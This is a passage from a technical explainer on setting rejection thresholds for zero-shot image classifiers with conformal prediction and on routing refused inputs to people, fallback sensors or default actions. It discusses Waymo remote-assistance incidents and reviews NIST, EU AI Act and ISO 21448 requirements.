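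## Setting the threshold and handling refused inputs

A threshold copied from a paper is a poor choice because scores vary with the model, class list and site. Users should set the threshold using pictures taken where the classifier will be used.

### A threshold from local examples

The usual method has three steps and needs no unlisted pictures:

1. The user collects pictures at the site and checks that each one shows a listed class.
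2. The program computes their rejection scores, using the same model, class list and prompt wording that it will use later.
3. The user sets the threshold at the score that 95% of the pictures exceed.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting this kind of threshold with a guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a version for spotting outliers that limits how often a program refuses inputs that resemble the examples.

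Suppose the user has 200 examples and will tolerate refusing 5% of listed pictures. The threshold is then the 10th-lowest of the 200 scores. A new listed picture is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, and 10 of those places are below the threshold, so the chance of a refusal is 10/201, or just under 5%. With *n* examples and a tolerated refusal rate *r*, the threshold is the *k*th-lowest score, where *k* is *r* × (*n* + 1) rounded down. With fewer than 19 examples and a 5% rate, *k* is zero, and the program can't refuse anything without breaking the guarantee.

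This works for any model and any score, however bad, as long as the examples and the new listed pictures are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Two hundred frames of the same cow on a sunny afternoon don't meet this condition if the camera will also run at night.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of examples the user might have collected. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that the rate may be higher for the particular set the user has. For 95% of possible sets, the true refusal rate will be between 2.4% and 8.4% with 200 independent examples, and between 3.7% and 6.4% with 1,000. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, derive an upper limit on the rate that holds at every threshold at once, so a user can compare several thresholds before choosing one.

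Setting the threshold to accept 95% of listed inputs doesn't guarantee that the program will detect unlisted ones. If the scores were random numbers, the program would still accept 95% of dogs, but it would also accept 95% of foxes. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) makes the same point in terms of hypothesis tests, where limiting false alarms often reduces power, the ability to reject what should be rejected.

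The user also needs examples from unlisted classes to learn how well the classifier detects them. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds an "unknown" label and assigns it to every calibration example whose class was missing from the training data. The guarantee then applies to the mix of inputs in the calibration examples, so if they include foxes but no badgers, it doesn't cover a site where badgers turn up.

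### The same threshold with different inputs

The table shows what happens as unlisted inputs make up more of the 10,000 inputs a classifier receives. The classifier's threshold accepts 95% of listed inputs, and its FPR95 is 30%, so it refuses 70% of unlisted ones.

| Share of inputs that are unlisted | Listed inputs refused | Unlisted inputs refused | Refusals that are mistaken | Accepted inputs that are unlisted |
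|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 495 | 70 | 88% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 450 | 700 | 39% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 250 | 3,500 | 7% | 24% |

If 1% of the inputs are unlisted, the program refuses 565 inputs, but 88% of those belong to a listed class and should have been accepted. A person who spends a minute checking each refusal would need more than nine hours to find 70 unlisted inputs. If half of the inputs are unlisted, nearly every refusal is correct, but 24% of the accepted inputs are unlisted and so have a wrong label.

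By the logic of Chow's rule, this threshold is worth using in the first row only if a refusal is less than about an eighth as harmful as an error (70/565). In the last row, it is worth using even if a refusal is 93% as harmful as an error. Both limits are a little too strict, because the classifier would have mislabelled some of the listed inputs it refuses.

The deployer therefore has to estimate how common unlisted inputs are. The most reliable way is to label a random sample of everything the camera records, including what the program accepted. If a sample of 300 pictures contains no unlisted ones, their share is probably below 1%. If 20 of 200 are unlisted, the share is probably between 6% and 15%. The refusal rate alone is a poor estimate, because the 11.5% in the middle row of the table could equally come from bad lighting.

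A random sample is much less useful for measuring FPR95 when unlisted inputs are rare. If they make up 1% of inputs, a sample of 300 pictures contains about three. Measuring an FPR95 of 30% to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 unlisted pictures, so the user would have to label roughly 8,000 random ones. Deliberately gathering pictures of likely unlisted subjects is less work, but it only tests the kinds somebody thought of.

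### When a threshold stops being valid

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured how well conformal thresholds work when the setting changes. They studied a related use of conformal prediction, in which the program returns a set of class names instead of one. The user picks a threshold so that the set includes the right name for, say, 90% of inputs like the examples. Papers on conformal prediction call this percentage "coverage", but in selective classification "coverage" means the share of inputs that get an answer. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) introduced the method for models like CLIP, using a small set of labelled examples.

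Sharma and Dutta set thresholds on 25,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, aiming for the classifier's set of possible names to include the right one 90% of the time. They then used the same thresholds on other collections. The table shows how often the set included the right name. OpenCLIP is a version of CLIP trained on a different image collection.

| Pictures | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
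| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 90.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled earlier models) | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

(For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, they set the threshold using only the 200 classes in those collections.)

The drop from 90% to 86% on sketches was spread very unevenly across classes. For 10–12% of the classes, the set included the right name less than 70% of the time, and for the worst class it never did. Larger models were more accurate, but about as many of their classes fell below 70%. Results on the original photographs barely helped predict which classes would fail. A rejection threshold can hide the same problem. If 96% of a farmer's examples are cows, the program could refuse every sheep and still accept 95% of listed animals.

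Setting a separate threshold for each class would fix this in principle, but it requires many labelled examples. Even with 15 labelled sketches per class, or 15,000 in total, the classifier correctly named sketches from the worst class only about half of the time. A user with five classes could label far more examples of each.

It also matters which setting is used to choose the threshold. Thresholds set on sketches reached about 93% on ordinary photographs, above the target, but thresholds set on photographs fell short on sketches. Someone who expects both day and night pictures could therefore use the night ones as examples. However, night pictures usually score lower, so a rejection threshold set on them would also be lower and would accept more daytime pictures of foxes.

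Editing the class list can invalidate a threshold even if the camera never moves. Sharma and Dutta set a threshold with 250 class names, then added 750 others, none of which was the right answer for any test picture. When the threshold applied to each name's softmax score, the set of names that passed it included the right one only 78–80% of the time instead of 90%, because the new names took a share of the total probability. With another score, which adds up the shares of the right name and those ranked above it, the right name was included at most 3.7 percentage points less often. Setting a new threshold with the full list restored the original 90%.

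MCM is an extreme case. A threshold of 0.345 that works for three names would refuse every picture if the list had 100.

A new model needs a new threshold for similar reasons. SigLIP's raw class scores don't sum to one. When Sharma and Dutta used them in the score that adds up shares, the sets contained 568 names on average, compared with about five after they converted the raw scores with a softmax.

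When the farmer deletes "horse" from the list, they must also remove the horse pictures from the set of examples. Those pictures are then useful for testing whether the program refuses horses, as it now should.

### Where a refused input goes

Sending refused inputs to a person is the obvious fallback, and driverless cars give some evidence about how well it works at scale. Their staff also answer when the program has low confidence, although the cars aren't multi-use classifiers and the requests aren't always about unlisted objects.

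On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The findings are preliminary and don't explain why the assistant got it wrong.

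Stopping had been the right thing to do, so consulting a person made the outcome worse. We can't tell from one case how often that happens. Seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their cars need help from staff, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's 2026 report on their answers to his questions. Without a count of requests, nobody outside the companies can calculate an error rate. The companies also assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the car in this case followed it.

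The other difficulty is the workload for the people who handle refused inputs. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. The delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

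Two months later, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control*. If each request took half a minute (an invented figure), they could answer 8,400 an hour, or 2.8 per car. That could be enough on a normal day, but a queue would grow if every car needed help at three confusing junctions an hour.

Refusals tend to arrive together because one change in the setting affects many inputs at once. Fog, a broken lamp or a software update can affect a whole set of cameras, as the power cut affected the cars, so staffing for the average refusal rate is not enough. In Sharma and Dutta's tests, refusing every sketch whose set had more than five names would have sent 53% of the sketches to a person when the classifier was CLIP and 26% when it was SigLIP, although every sketch belonged to a listed class.

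Waymo responded to the blackout partly by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the number of requests but also removes a human check, so it is an improvement only if the cars are usually right in those cases.

Reporting a broader class, as SpeciesNet does, needs no staff. But adding up softmax scores to get the broader class works badly for a multi-use classifier. If the only classes are dog, cat and rabbit, their scores sum to 1.0 for every picture, so the program would report "mammal" with a score of 1.0 even for a truck. The broader class needs its own test, such as a threshold on how well the picture matches the word "mammal".

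A second sensor helps if its mistakes differ from the camera's. Suppose the camera's classifier accepts 30% of unlisted inputs, a scale under the gate accepts 10%, and the program answers only when both accept. If their errors are independent, 3% of unlisted inputs get through. If the camera's classifier also accepts every unlisted input that the scale accepts, 10% get through. Requiring both to accept also causes more mistaken refusals, because two sensors that each accept 95% of listed inputs may together accept only about 90%. A scale would easily distinguish a truck from a rabbit, but it may not distinguish a fox from a large cat, because they can weigh about the same.

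The last option is a cautious default action, such as keeping a gate shut or slowing a car. The system can take this action immediately, without waiting for a person. Waymo told the senator's office that messages take an average of 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and its overseas assistants. At 40 mph, a car covers about 9 metres in the half second it takes to send a question and its answer, and about 90 more if the assistant needs five seconds to look at the picture. The default action therefore has to remain safe for as long as the person may take to reply.

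Finding such an action can be hard. Several companies told the senator's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time. Pulling over is sensible for one car on a quiet road, but a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, pointed out that some stopped robotaxis blocked others during the San Francisco power cut. A stopped car can also hold up an ambulance. In the Thai clinics, a refusal could make a patient miss a day's work.

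Refusing to classify an input is dangerous when doing nothing has consequences. A wildlife camera can leave a picture unlabelled for a month, but a car in traffic has to act within a second, and braking hard for every unfamiliar object would cause crashes too. In such cases, the designer should compare the harm from each possible action, including the one that follows a refusal, instead of assuming that refusing is safe. When an answer is withdrawn, everyone who might act on it also has to be told, as the cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County showed.

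### What official documents require

In the United States, the closest thing to a general requirement is the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) includes the goal that a system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". Under the framework, organisations should also document those limits, test the system in conditions similar to those they will use it in, and record how far the results generalise.

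These goals fit the problem of unlisted inputs well, but the framework is voluntary, sets no maximum error rate and doesn't define how to measure a safe failure. The remaining risk should stay within a "risk tolerance" that each organisation sets for itself, so a company could tolerate an FPR95 of 60% and still follow the framework. According to NIST's page on the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the agency is revising the 2023 version and released a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure.

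The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules on this subject don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, so a farmer's animal counter would probably be exempt. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, delayed these rules, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for standalone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into products. One reason for the delay was to have technical standards ready before the rules apply.

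According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise in their surroundings. Developers may achieve this with backup and fail-safe plans, for example. They must also state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in its instructions. The European Commission's *Article 13* page adds that the instructions must give the system's intended purpose and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy.

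The Act comes closest to describing rejection in one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. *Recital 75*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, suggests mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation outside "certain predetermined boundaries". A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself.

The AI Act also lacks a measurable requirement here. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define its main terms, and CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) treats the meaning of "appropriate accuracy" as an open question. Unless the coming standards require more, a developer could report accuracy only for inputs that belong to a listed class. For a multi-use classifier, that figure would also cover only the class lists the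 developer tested.

For road vehicles, the most detailed guidance on unexpected situations is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that occur when nothing has broken, for instance because a system can't perceive its surroundings correctly. In one example, which is close to an unlisted input, a car can't handle an uncommon road sign because the specification left it out. The standard also covers remote assistance that could create a hazard, which would include a wrong answer about a school bus.

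The standard covers the evaluation of unknown hazardous scenarios in a separate clause. Nobody can list these scenarios in advance, so the developer has to argue that the car is unlikely to meet many more of them. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the aim as showing that this likelihood is "sufficiently low". ISO (2022) asks the developer to set an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per X kilometres, and a validation target, such as Y hours of driving without hazardous behaviour, but it does not give values for X and Y.

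Even a modest X can require a long test. To show with 95% confidence that a hazard occurs less than once per million kilometres, a developer needs about three million kilometres without an occurrence, and the result holds only for roads like those tested. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. This one is current, but ISO marked it for revision in October 2025.

The newest rules for driverless cars take a similar approach. A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for these cars on June 24, 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life (UN News, 2026). A meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs shows that the drafts relied more on a written safety case, monitoring in service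 and this management system than on strict pass/fail tests. The forum also prepared a companion technical regulation, which takes effect only through each country's own rule-making (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).
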